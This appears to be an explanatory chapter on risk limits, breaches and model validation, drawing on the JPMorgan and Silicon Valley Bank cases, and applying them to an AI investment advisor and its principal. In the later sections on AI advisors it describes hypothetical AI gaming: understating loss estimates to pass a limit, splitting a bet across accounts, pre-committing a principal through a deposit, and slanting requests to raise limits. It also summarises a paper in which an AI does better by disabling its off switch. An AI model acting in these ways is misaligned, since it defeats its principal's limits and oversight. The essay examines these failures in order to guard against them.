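Value at risk does not measure losses beyond its threshold. A 95% value at risk would show no loss from a 4% chance of ruin, even if the amount at stake were ten times larger. This is particularly dangerous with an advisor that searches hard for expected value, because options whose losses fall just beyond the threshold will look profitable and safe.

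The combined value at risk of separate units can also exceed the sum of their limits, even when each unit stays within its own. If two units each hold an independent option with a 4% chance of losing $100,000, the value at risk for each unit shows no loss. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one such loss, and their combined value at risk is $95,000. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the total for the whole never exceeds the sum for its parts.

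Expected shortfall would reveal the 4% chance of ruin, but it is an average, so milder results can mask a rare catastrophe. By this measure, the option with a 1% chance of ruin is slightly safer than half the coin bet. An advisor that accepted such an option every day would more likely than not ruin the principal within 69 days.

Neither measure corrects for a mistaken probability. If the 1% chance of ruin is really 2%, the expected shortfall is $38,800 instead of $18,400, and the option loses money on average. Investec supplements both measures with stress tests, in which staff work out what the bank would lose in severe market conditions. A principal could likewise combine a limit on expected shortfall with a ceiling on the largest loss, so that an error in the probabilities cannot cost them everything.

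### Where limits fall short

Limits are cruder than a full description of someone's risk attitude. The principal with logarithmic utility would choose to take about 42% of the coin bet. Under the $20,000 ceiling the advisor takes 50%, which is worth only about $80 less to the principal. The difference grows when the odds change. If the chance of heads were 41%, the advisor would still take half the bet, risking $20,000 for an expected gain of $500. The principal would want only about 4% of the bet, and would rather decline it than take half. If the chance of heads were 60%, the principal would want 83%, but the ceiling would limit them to half.

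The miser does worse, because taking half the coin bet leaves them with a position they value at $92,500, which is $7,500 less than if they had declined. A miser may name $20,000 as the most they could stand to lose without asking the advisor to risk it.

The principal could add a minimum return, telling the advisor to use the allowance only when each dollar of possible loss brings at least, say, 10 cents of expected gain. This would rule out the bet with a 41% chance of heads, which brings 2.5 cents. The rule acts as a penalty within a limit and combines the strengths of both. But by setting the minimum, the principal is again describing their risk attitude, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

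A limit also stays the same however much expected value the principal gives up by keeping to it. If heads paid $600,000, the whole coin bet would gain $280,000 on average. An advisor that only obeyed the $20,000 ceiling would take half the bet and forgo $140,000 of expected gain. The shadow price would show this, because each extra dollar of permitted loss would add $7 of expected gain. Many people would raise the ceiling if they knew that.

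If the bet were all or nothing, the advisor would have to decline it. Allowing one more dollar of loss would add nothing to the expected gain until the ceiling reached $40,000, when the gain would jump from zero to $280,000. For choices it can't divide, the advisor should therefore also report the nearest ceiling at which its recommendation would change.

A bank's board is an imperfect model for a single principal, because the final risk appetite figure may not match the risk attitude of anyone involved. Board members may have different attitudes to risk, executives draft the risk appetite statement for them, and the Financial Stability Board expects the statement to reflect customers' interests as well as the bank's duty to shareholders. At some institutions, senior managers approve the statement and the board merely notes it. The Financial Stability Board encourages supervisors to check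 that directors did not simply "rubber stamp" what management proposed.

That is partly an advantage, because a miser and a gambler who share an account could agree on a $20,000 ceiling without deciding how to average their risk functions. But banks have limits largely because their losses can fall on depositors and the wider economy. In this respect a bank is more like the business owner who could pass a loss on to customers than like someone being careful with their own savings. People who stake only their own money have no depositors to protect and no supervisor to answer to, so they can raise their ceiling whenever a bet tempts them.

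## What happens when a limit is breached

A risk limit does not constrain a principal who raises it whenever a bet is tempting. Banks face the same temptation, so they decide in advance what must happen when measured exposure exceeds a limit, which is called a breach.

Suppose the principal with $100,000 keeps part of it in shares and wants to lose no more than $20,000 if share prices fall by 40%. The limit then allows $50,000 of shares. The principal also sets an early-warning threshold at a possible loss of $18,000, which leaves them time to think before they reach the limit.

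| Value of shares | Loss if prices fall 40% | What the advisor does |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $16,000 | Carries on as normal |
| $45,000 | $18,000 | Warns the principal and buys only after checking the remaining room |
| $50,000 | $20,000 | Stops buying |
| $55,000 | $22,000 | Reports a breach, then sells $5,000 of shares or asks for a waiver |

A waiver is temporary permission to stay above the limit, and it should state an amount and an end date, such as $22,000 until the end of the month. Someone also has to record when the breach began, what caused it, who decided what to do and when the exposure came back down. In this example, nobody broke a rule because a rise in share prices caused the breach, but it still counts as a breach because the principal could now lose $22,000.

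Escalation means passing a breach up to someone with the authority to settle it. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the head of a business line promptly reports a breach to the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer takes any material breach to the chief executive and the board if it could push the bank beyond its risk appetite or endanger its finances. The chief executive needs a policy for notifying the board and the supervisor of serious breaches, and the board must make sure someone acts on them. Internal auditors check whether staff are finding and reporting breaches properly. Managers must also be able to act on exposures that are close to a limit, which is the purpose of an early warning.

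Banking rules can also require a bank to set out disciplinary action for excessive risk-taking. The threat of discipline deters traders from deliberately exceeding limits, but it also gives them a reason to keep breaches out of the reports.

### A new model at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, went through much of this procedure and still lost at least $6.2 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies are likely to repay their debts. In mid-January, the office's trades helped push the whole bank's value at risk above its $125 million limit for four days in a row.

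After staff reported the breach, chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. This was an ordinary waiver with an amount and an end date. But the office did not use the time to reduce its positions, because it expected a new value-at-risk model to solve the problem. When the bank approved the model at the end of January, the office's measured value at risk immediately fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach.

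The traders then bought more, and the face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. Another measure, an estimate of how much the portfolio could lose in a bad year, reached $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss. A risk manager in the office dismissed that figure as "garbage".

In January 2013, JPMorgan's own task force reported that an employee of the Chief Investment Office had developed the new model. It ran on spreadsheets into which people copied data by hand. One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 20% instead of 40%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the calculated volatility, which would lower the value at risk.

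The trading side of the office had argued that the old model overstated the risk. A review group outside the office approved the replacement, but it did little testing, and the task force found signs that the group had hurried under pressure from the office. In May, the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

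### A new assumption at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank kept its model but changed one of the inputs. The bank, which mostly served technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds and mortgage securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. It measured this risk partly by its economic value of equity, the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. Staff recalculated this value with higher and lower interest rates, and a limit set how far it could fall.

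The result depends heavily on how long depositors will leave their money in the bank. For example, a hypothetical bank with $100 of assets and $90 of deposits has $10 of equity. Its assets have a duration of 4, so they lose about 4% of their value, or $4, when interest rates rise by one percentage point. If the deposits have a duration of 2, the same rise reduces the value of what the bank owes by about $1.80, so equity falls by about $2.20, or 22%.

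Now suppose staff decide that customers will keep their deposits longer, and raise the duration of the deposits to 3. The value of what the bank owes then falls by $2.70, and equity falls by only $1.30, or 13%. A bank with a 15% limit is now back within its limit, although it has sold no bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank made this kind of change in April 2022. It had been breaching its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) describes the new assumption about deposits as poorly supported. A consultant and the bank's own analysts had studied the deposits, but the bank had little historical data, its deposits had recently grown rapidly, and rising rates tend to make customers move their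 money sooner.

The change brought the measure back within its limits. Between March and July 2022 the bank also removed hedges that would have protected its income against rising interest rates. Rates kept rising, customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest, and the measure exceeded its limits again.

The procedure for handling breaches had failed long before then. The board's risk appetite statement covered only net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid), tested only against a gradual fall in rates, and omitted the economic value of equity. Staff reported the breaches to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that managers had told the full board. The bank's policy did not specify how to report a prolonged breach.

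Supervisors knew about the breaches too. In the 2020 examination, an examiner proposed a written advisory about the bank's failure to escalate and correct them. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* cites a report for the fourth quarter of 2021 that recorded a breach of the same limits. Yet supervisors kept rating the bank's handling of market risk as satisfactory, and were still preparing to downgrade that rating when the bank failed. The public had less information. According to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*, the bank left the economic value of equity out of its last annual report, filed on 24 February 2023, without explaining why.

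On 8 March the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion of withdrawals on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

Silicon Valley Bank might have failed even if it had stayed within its interest rate limit. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and many depositors knew one another and withdrew their money together. But if the bank had held fewer long-term securities or kept the hedges it removed, the losses that frightened depositors would have been smaller.

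### Keeping the measurement independent

Both banks got back under a limit while their risk stayed the same or grew. In each case, people who wanted to keep a profitable position helped measure its risk. Pay made this worse at Silicon Valley Bank, where senior managers' compensation depended on short-term earnings and share returns but not on any measure of risk. The people pursuing the return should therefore not control the limit or the risk measurement.

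A bank can have good reason to change a model. Customers may leave their deposits in place for longer than the bank assumed, and keeping a bad estimate would make the limit too strict. But a change that happens to end a breach deserves more suspicion than one made at any other time. A bank can keep applying the old measurement until independent reviewers approve the new one, and report both figures for some months afterwards. JPMorgan's managers would then have seen $132 million beside $66 million, and would have had to explain the difference before allowing the traders to buy more.

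Banks call this independent review model validation. The current US guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made.

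Silicon Valley Bank had a financial risk group and internal auditors, but the risk group worked with the business more than it challenged it. The auditors had been flagging incorrect data and weak control of the interest rate models since December 2020, but they did not have the standing to get these problems fixed.

Validators examine a model's assumptions and design. At Silicon Valley Bank, that would have meant asking what evidence showed that deposits would stay for longer. Validators also compare the model's predictions with what later happens. Losses exceed a correct 95% value at risk on about one trading day in twenty. If daily results follow a normal distribution and the model's figure is half the correct one, losses will exceed it on about one day in five. That is about four times in 20 trading days instead of once, so a serious error can show up within weeks.

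Silicon Valley Bank did not make such comparisons. In November 2022, its supervisors found that the bank's simulations had predicted rising net interest income when it was falling.

The Federal Reserve's guidance says that banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A breach can easily look like an urgent need. Using an unvalidated model to end the breach would defeat the purpose of the limit, but a bank could still use one to detect further risks.

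The guidance is also weaker than a rule. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should work out suitable controls for these systems through their own risk management. Leung (2026) reports in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* that the agencies plan a separate request for information about AI model risk.

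The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to choose investments, a statistical model to estimate their possible losses, and a line of code to block anything above the limit. The guidance covers only the statistical model, so the bank has to decide for itself how to test whether the agent can influence that model's inputs or get around the block.

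### An AI advisor at its limit

An AI advisor may search for the best return, estimate the possible loss and write the report that the principal reads, which gives it more control over the measurement than JPMorgan's traders had. The earlier option with a 1% chance of ruin is within a $20,000 limit on expected shortfall, but would exceed it if the chance were 2%. An advisor could therefore make the option permissible by lowering its estimate from 2% to 1%, even though the actual risk would be unchanged.

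This can happen even if the advisor is honest. If it searches through thousands of options, those with underestimated risks will tend to pass the check and look attractive. The separate program or person that checks the advisor's exposure should therefore also supply the loss estimates, and the advisor should not be able to edit them. If the advisor has evidence that an estimate is too high, it can submit that evidence and leave the option alone until someone else has reviewed the evidence.

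Sometimes the best option will clearly lie outside the limit. The earlier all-or-nothing bet that pays $600,000 on heads gains $280,000 on average, but it could lose $40,000 when the principal's ceiling is $20,000. The advisor should decline it, choose the best option within the ceiling, and tell the principal about the bet and the ceiling that would allow it.

If the offer expires before the principal replies, they miss a bet that many people would have wanted. This is a fair objection to limits from someone who thinks advisors should maximise expected value. The principal can make such misses less likely by writing an exception in advance, for instance by allowing the advisor to risk up to $40,000 once a year when the expected gain is at least five times the possible loss. The expected gain here is seven times the possible loss, so the advisor could accept under that exception. Without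 a written exception, the advisor could not accept merely because it predicted that the principal would have agreed to one.

The advisor also should not look for a way to pass the check without respecting its purpose. If the bet could be divided, the advisor might place two half-bets on the same coin toss through two accounts. Each half-bet could lose only $20,000, but the principal would lose $40,000 if the coin landed tails.

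A breach caused by the market needs a different response, because the principal already holds the position and doing nothing leaves them exposed. When the shares in the earlier example reach $55,000, the advisor should stop buying, report the breach and follow whatever instruction the principal has left. A sensible instruction would cover the case where the principal does not answer. For example, it might tell the advisor to wait two days and then sell $5,000 of shares.

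The principal might prefer a waiver when an immediate sale would bring a poor price. A stake in a private company, for example, may fetch far less in a hurried sale than in one arranged over several months. But waiting can also increase the loss. Silicon Valley Bank could have reduced its bond holdings before interest rates rose, and by March 2023 selling them meant a loss large enough to alarm its depositors. An advisor asking for a waiver should estimate the cost of selling now and the cost of selling later if prices fall.

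The hardest case is a limit that the advisor thinks is mistaken. Suppose the principal associates options with gambling and so has banned them. An option is a contract that gives the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. The advisor sees that spending $1,000 on options to sell the principal's shares near today's price would protect the principal against a crash. The ban now makes the principal less safe, so the advisor has a good argument for changing it.

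The advisor should make that argument and keep to the ban in the meantime. The principal set limits partly because the advisor's judgment might be wrong, and an advisor that ignores a limit whenever it is confident removes that protection when it is confident but wrong. JPMorgan's traders also believed that the old model exaggerated their risk. Even if the advisor is right about the options, the principal can't know that until someone has checked the reasoning.

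An advisor can act as if permission had been granted without technically exceeding the limit. For example, it might reserve the $600,000 bet by paying a $5,000 deposit, which is well within the $20,000 ceiling but which the principal forfeits if they refuse. While waiting for an answer, an advisor should not raise the cost of refusing.

### How often to ask, and how hard to argue

Asking the principal to raise a limit takes up their time. In the original coin bet, each extra dollar of permitted loss adds 25 cents of expected gain. If answering a request takes $50 worth of the principal's time, asking for an increase of less than $200 is not worth it, even if they always agree. If they agree to only one request in four, the increase has to be at least $800. An advisor could save smaller requests for a monthly review, but it should always report a breach, because the principal has already said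 they want to know.

Frequent requests also weaken the limit. Suppose a careful principal should refuse a request but has a 5% chance of approving it by mistake each time. If the advisor asks 20 times and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one approval is about 64%, even if the advisor's argument never improves. A refusal should therefore stand until the facts change, and each new request should mention the earlier ones and state what is different.

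Repeated breach reports can become routine. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee received such reports while the breaches went on for years. To prevent this, a principal could require that any breach lasting more than a month be reported to someone who has not yet dealt with it. A company could choose the full board, and a person managing their own savings could choose a relative or an accountant.

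Persuasion is harder to restrict, because the principal needs the advisor's reasons to decide well. An advisor built to maximise expected value within a limit will score better if the principal raises the limit, so it has an incentive to word its advice to encourage that. It could describe the $600,000 bet as a gain of $280,000 on average, or as an even chance of losing twice what the principal was prepared to lose. Both descriptions are true, but the principal may decide differently depending on which one they hear.

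A fixed format for requests would help. Each request could list every outcome with its probability, the largest loss compared with the current limit, the source of the estimates and the best reason to refuse. It should also state the principal's risk capacity. The gambler with the tax bill can afford to lose only $30,000, so the advisor should not propose a $40,000 ceiling, however good the bet.

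The principal can also have increases to a limit take effect the next day and reductions take effect immediately. They will miss some offers that expire within hours, but will have time to reconsider an argument that persuaded them in the moment. This delay matters more for an individual than for a bank, where someone who wants to raise a limit usually has to convince several people.

If the record shows that the principal approves nearly every request to raise the limit, the limit may have been too low from the start, or the principal may have stopped reading the requests. Someone other than the advisor should find out which, for instance by asking the principal to explain in their own words what they could lose under the latest increase.

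## Whether expected value can be computed without judgments about risk

A principal who wants to apply their own risk tolerance to the coin bet needs odds and values that no one else has already adjusted for risk. An advisor that adjusts its figures out of caution or boldness makes part of the principal's decision. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid doing this.

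### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must make value judgments to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

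Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Treatment is then better on average whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the two errors were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50%. A doctor who says only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" has used some cutoff, and the patient can't tell which.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires such a judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. A laboratory might test whether a batch of vaccine is free of active polio virus. The evidence could be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a physician inoculating a child, so no single verdict suits both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would give the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey proposed giving both the same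 probability and letting each decide, which is how an AI advisor and its principal divide the work.

Jeffrey's argument against the minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest maximum risk, suggests a way to detect hidden caution. He objected that everyone who follows the rule acts as if nature were hostile to them personally. An advisor should give two clients the same probability of an event even if they have opposite stakes in it. If it tells a farmer who needs rain that the chance of rain is 20%, and tells a builder who needs a dry week that the chance of rain is 40%, it has adjusted at least one figure for what the client could lose.

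Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He wrote that scientists who determine that a probability is p are accepting the hypothesis that it is p, so they must again decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

The objection matters little for a single bet but more for a package of bets. Suppose the advisor is unsure whether the coin lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, and gives each possibility equal probability. The chance of heads on one toss is still 50%, and the coin bet gains $10,000 on average. But if the principal takes the package of 100 small bets on this coin, the chance of losing money is about 23%, compared with under 2% for a coin known to be fair. An advisor that reports only "50%" has decided for the principal that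 its doubt about the coin doesn't matter.

### Choices inside the analysis

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that scientists face inductive risk before they reach a conclusion. They can be wrong in choosing a method, classifying data or interpreting results, and each error can harm someone. Her examples come from experiments that tested whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as significant. With a stricter standard, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. They can reduce both kinds of error only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

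Douglas accepts Hempel's point that values don't affect whether evidence supports a hypothesis. Wanting a chemical to be safe is not evidence that it is safe. But people who use the results never see most of the choices behind them, so they can't make those choices themselves, as Jeffrey's proposal would require. They also tend to treat what scientists say as authoritative.

An AI advisor makes similar choices when it estimates rare losses. Suppose an investment has gained $2,000 each of the 300 times someone tried it, but could in theory wipe out the principal's entire $100,000. That record is consistent with several estimates of the probability of such a loss.

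| How the advisor estimates the chance of ruin | Estimate | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past attempts that ended in ruin | 0% | $2,000 |
| Average, if every possible rate was equally likely beforehand | 0.33% | $1,662 |
| Highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence | About 1% | About $980 |

Using the first estimate would be reckless, because 300 good results can't show that ruin is impossible. The second depends on an assumption about which rates were likely before anyone tried the investment, although it looks neutral. The third is deliberately cautious, so a principal who also applies their own caution will be more careful than they meant to be.

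*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same difficulty in deciding how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable. Risk estimates are least reliable for unlikely disasters, and a threshold can give people an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend the argument from inductive risk against Brian MacGillivray, who rejects it for risk assessment. They hold that no formal method can resolve all the trade-offs in an inquiry.

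The form of the advice can also require a judgment about risk. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends its conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Similarly, the designer of an app that labels investments "low", "medium" or "high" risk has to decide whether a 1% chance of ruin counts as low, and a principal who sees only the label can't undo that judgment.

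### A test in machine learning

Engineers often build the user's priorities into a model during training. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they penalise a missed case 99 times as heavily. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared this with Jeffrey's approach on chest X-rays. They trained one model with the 99-to-1 weights and one without, then adjusted the second model's predictions afterwards. When they scored both by the weighted standard, the model trained without the weights did better at every stage of training and in every run. They found the same advantage in a standard image-classification task.

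Autor and colleagues' explanation is that training teaches a model both to tell patients apart and to choose what to report. Heavy weights push all its predictions towards pneumonia, which suits the choice of what to report but reduces the benefit of learning to tell patients apart.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves more generally that if building in preferences makes extra information less valuable to the model, then a model trained without them is at least as good for anyone who maximises expected utility, whatever their priorities. Whether this condition holds depends on how engineers scale the weights, so they need to check it. The result also assumes that users can turn a probability into the right decision. When that takes too much effort, Gans shows that building in the preferences can be better. Separating estimates from preferences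 is therefore often good engineering, but it leaves the principal with more work.

### Counting caution twice

Weighted training also makes a model's output easy to misread. With 99-to-1 weights, a patient with a true 1% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 50%. A doctor who mistakes the score for a probability and applies the 1% cutoff will treat patients whose true chance is as low as about 1 in 9,800, because the engineer's weights and the doctor's cutoff both allow for the danger of missing a case.

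Caution can be hidden in utilities in the same way. Suppose an advisor asks the principal with logarithmic utility to compare $100,000 for certain with a gamble that leaves them with either $160,000 or $60,000. The advisor asks what chance of the $160,000 would make the two options equally good, and the principal says 52%. On a scale from 0 for $60,000 to 1 for $160,000, the advisor records a utility of 0.52 for $100,000, even though $100,000 is only 40% of the way up in dollars. This difference makes the principal refuse the coin bet at even odds, so the advisor doesn't need to add more caution.

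If the advisor adds Buchak's squared risk function anyway, because the principal has described themselves as careful, it will refuse the coin bet unless the chance of heads is at least 72%. At 60%, it will turn down a bet that the principal values at about $8,080 more than declining.

A loss limit can have the same effect. At 60%, a $20,000 ceiling stops this principal from taking as much of the bet as they want, which leaves them about $1,390 worse off by their own valuation. If they set the ceiling only because they dislike risk, they have counted that dislike twice. But the ceiling may have another purpose, such as keeping enough money for a tax bill or protecting them if the advisor's odds are wrong. An advisor needs to know why a limit exists before suggesting that it is redundant.

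The problem is familiar in health economics. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that the standard gamble, a method of valuing states of health, relies on choices under risk and gives a valid measure only if people are risk-neutral. The patient who may have caseopathy, for example, rates full health at 100, the side effects at 80 and untreated caseopathy at 0. With Buchak's squared function, the patient considers life with the side effects as good as an 89% chance of full health, so the standard gamble gives it a value of 89. A doctor who then applies the patient's risk function to that value will treat at any chance of caseopathy above 5.4%, although the patient wants treatment only above 10.6%.

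A doctor who averaged the values of 100, 89 and 0 would get the right cutoff, because the 89 already includes the patient's caution about this gamble. But it would be a mistake to read 89 as a measure of how good the patient's life is. An advisor meant to supply estimates without caution would do better to ask how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with the side effects. An answer of eight gives the value of 80 directly.

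### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An advisor can also overstate expected value even when its individual estimates are unbiased. If it compares several options and recommends the one with the highest modelled value, that value is probably too high, because this method favours options whose values were overestimated by chance. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

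In their simplest example, three options have the same true value, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 if there are ten options. So if ten bets each really gain $10,000 on average, and the advisor's errors have a standard deviation of $5,000, the best-looking bet will appear to gain about $17,700. The principal with logarithmic utility wants an average gain of about $12,000 to accept a spread like the coin bet's. They would refuse all ten bets if they knew the true average, but they might take one because of the advisor's estimate.

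Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overrated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose estimation error averages zero.

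The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. The figures below are for three options with equally spaced true values, and come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007). The original paper understated the effect, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overrating of the chosen one | Chance of choosing the best |
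|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Errors that all the options share have less effect on the choice between them, because they don't favor one option over another. An advisor that is too optimistic about the whole stock market may still rank shares correctly, but it will overstate every share's return.

The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best available, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate. But a principal with a risk tolerance uses the estimate to decide whether the gain justifies the risk, so an inflated estimate can change their decision even when the options are ranked correctly.

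The ranking can also be wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The advisor starts with the average gain from similar options and moves further towards an estimate the more reliable it is. Suppose similar options gain $8,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000. The advisor estimates that option A will gain $12,000, with a standard error of $2,000, and that option B will gain $16,000, with a standard error of $10,000. The adjustment reduces A to about $11,450 and B to $9,600, so A now ranks above B.

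An advisor that recommends A because it has better estimates is maximising expected value, though it might seem risk-averse to someone who saw only the original estimates. Likewise, a principal who distrusts a spectacular forecast may not be risk-averse. But if the advisor has already made the adjustment, the principal shouldn't discount B again for the same reason.

Ben-Haim asks where the starting assumptions should come from. If the advisor assumed that the gains from such options had a standard deviation of $10,000 instead of $5,000, its adjusted figures would be about $11,850 for A and $12,000 for B, and it would recommend B. The advisor has to choose that standard deviation partly by judgment, so Rudner's question about how serious an error would be applies to this choice too.

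Selection also biases the estimates of an advisor that considers options one at a time and recommends only those that look profitable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies this in language models that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score well. In dollar terms, suppose every proposal loses $1,000 and the estimates have a standard error of $1,000. About 16% of proposals will still look profitable, with an average estimated gain of about $530. Their estimates are too high by about $1,530, even though the errors average zero across all proposals.

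Accurate estimates do not always lead to good decisions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and well calibrated on its data but has the wrong shape, so the search for the best treatment leads to an extreme dose where the model fails. In one version, the model predicts 75% of the best possible outcome, but the patient gets no benefit. Testing the model on separate data of the same kind does not reveal the problem, because the extreme dose is outside the conditions the model has learned. A ceiling on the largest possible loss still helps in this case.

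### When obedience beats the advisor's own estimate

Errors about what the principal wants can be as damaging as errors about the odds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows their own preferences but sometimes gives a robot the wrong order. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does whatever it estimates would serve them best.

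The second robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one if its model of the person is correct, and better if the person makes mistakes it can fix. It should obey every order only if the person never makes a mistake. This supports an advisor that sometimes overrides its principal, but only if the advisor's model of the principal is correct.

In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the person cared about ten features of each action. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features still outperformed an obedient robot. A robot whose model left out features that mattered could do worse, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. An advisor that models only a person's wealth could make this mistake with a patient or investor who values safety for its own sake, treating their cautious choices as errors and correcting them.

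The same simulations tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys ten orders while checking how often its own model would have agreed with orders it hadn't seen before. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than the one without the check when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were. The simulated person has no risk attitude beyond the rewards themselves, so the result doesn't show that an advisor should defer about risk in particular. But a model can easily leave out a risk attitude, and Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

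Whether an AI should defer also depends on what it and the person each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI that can act, shut down or wait for a person who may switch it off. The AI can always defer to a person who is perfectly rational and fully informed, and never needs to defer if it is fully informed itself. When each sees only part of the situation, the AI may do better by disabling the switch, even if the person is perfectly rational. Most advisors and principals have only partial information, since the advisor may know more about the odds while the principal knows about next month's tax bill. By explaining what it knows, an advisor can bring the principal closer to being fully informed, and so closer to the case where it can always defer.

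### Separating assessment from management

US regulators faced the same problem with toxic chemicals. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished estimating how much harm a hazard could do (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it in light of costs, law and public values (risk management). Assessors would identify the hazard, work out how harm varies with dose, estimate people's exposure and describe the overall risk.

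The Council wanted agencies to keep the two activities conceptually distinct, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. It recognised that assessors have to make assumptions that science can't settle. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals at a high dose, and people receive a hundredth of that dose. If the harm is proportional to the dose, the chemical will cause 1,000 extra cancers per million people. If the harm is proportional to the square of the dose, it will cause 10, and if low doses are harmless, it will cause none. The Council recommended written guidelines for choosing between such assumptions, so that assessors would not pick whichever one gave the answer managers wanted in each case.

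Its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, placed less weight on the boundary. It argued that a technically sound assessment can still fail the people it is meant to help if it answers the wrong question or omits harms they care about. It therefore recommended that analysts and the people affected deliberate together from the start, including about how to define the problem. The Council still considered technical analysis essential, but no longer treated the description of risk as a summary that experts hand over at the end.

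An AI advisor could follow both reports by agreeing its main assumptions with the principal before it analyses any option. The advisor would then find it harder to pick assumptions that make a favoured option look good, and the principal could add concerns the advisor had missed. This also guards against convenient model changes like those that ended the breaches at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank.

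### What the advisor should disclose

A principal who will apply their own risk tolerance needs the full distribution of outcomes, including how sure the advisor is of the probabilities. For the 100 small bets on the doubtful coin, the advisor should report the 23% chance of losing money and explain that an error in the coin's estimated probability would affect every bet. It should also say how many options it compared and whether it adjusted the estimate for the top-ranked option to account for the optimizer's curse.

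For rare losses, the advisor should report the evidence and the probabilities at which its advice would change. The investment that might wipe out the principal's $100,000 has a positive expected gain if the chance of ruin is below about 1.96%. It stays within a $20,000 limit on expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 5% of cases) only if that chance is below about 1.08%. The principal can compare both thresholds with the record of 300 attempts without a loss.

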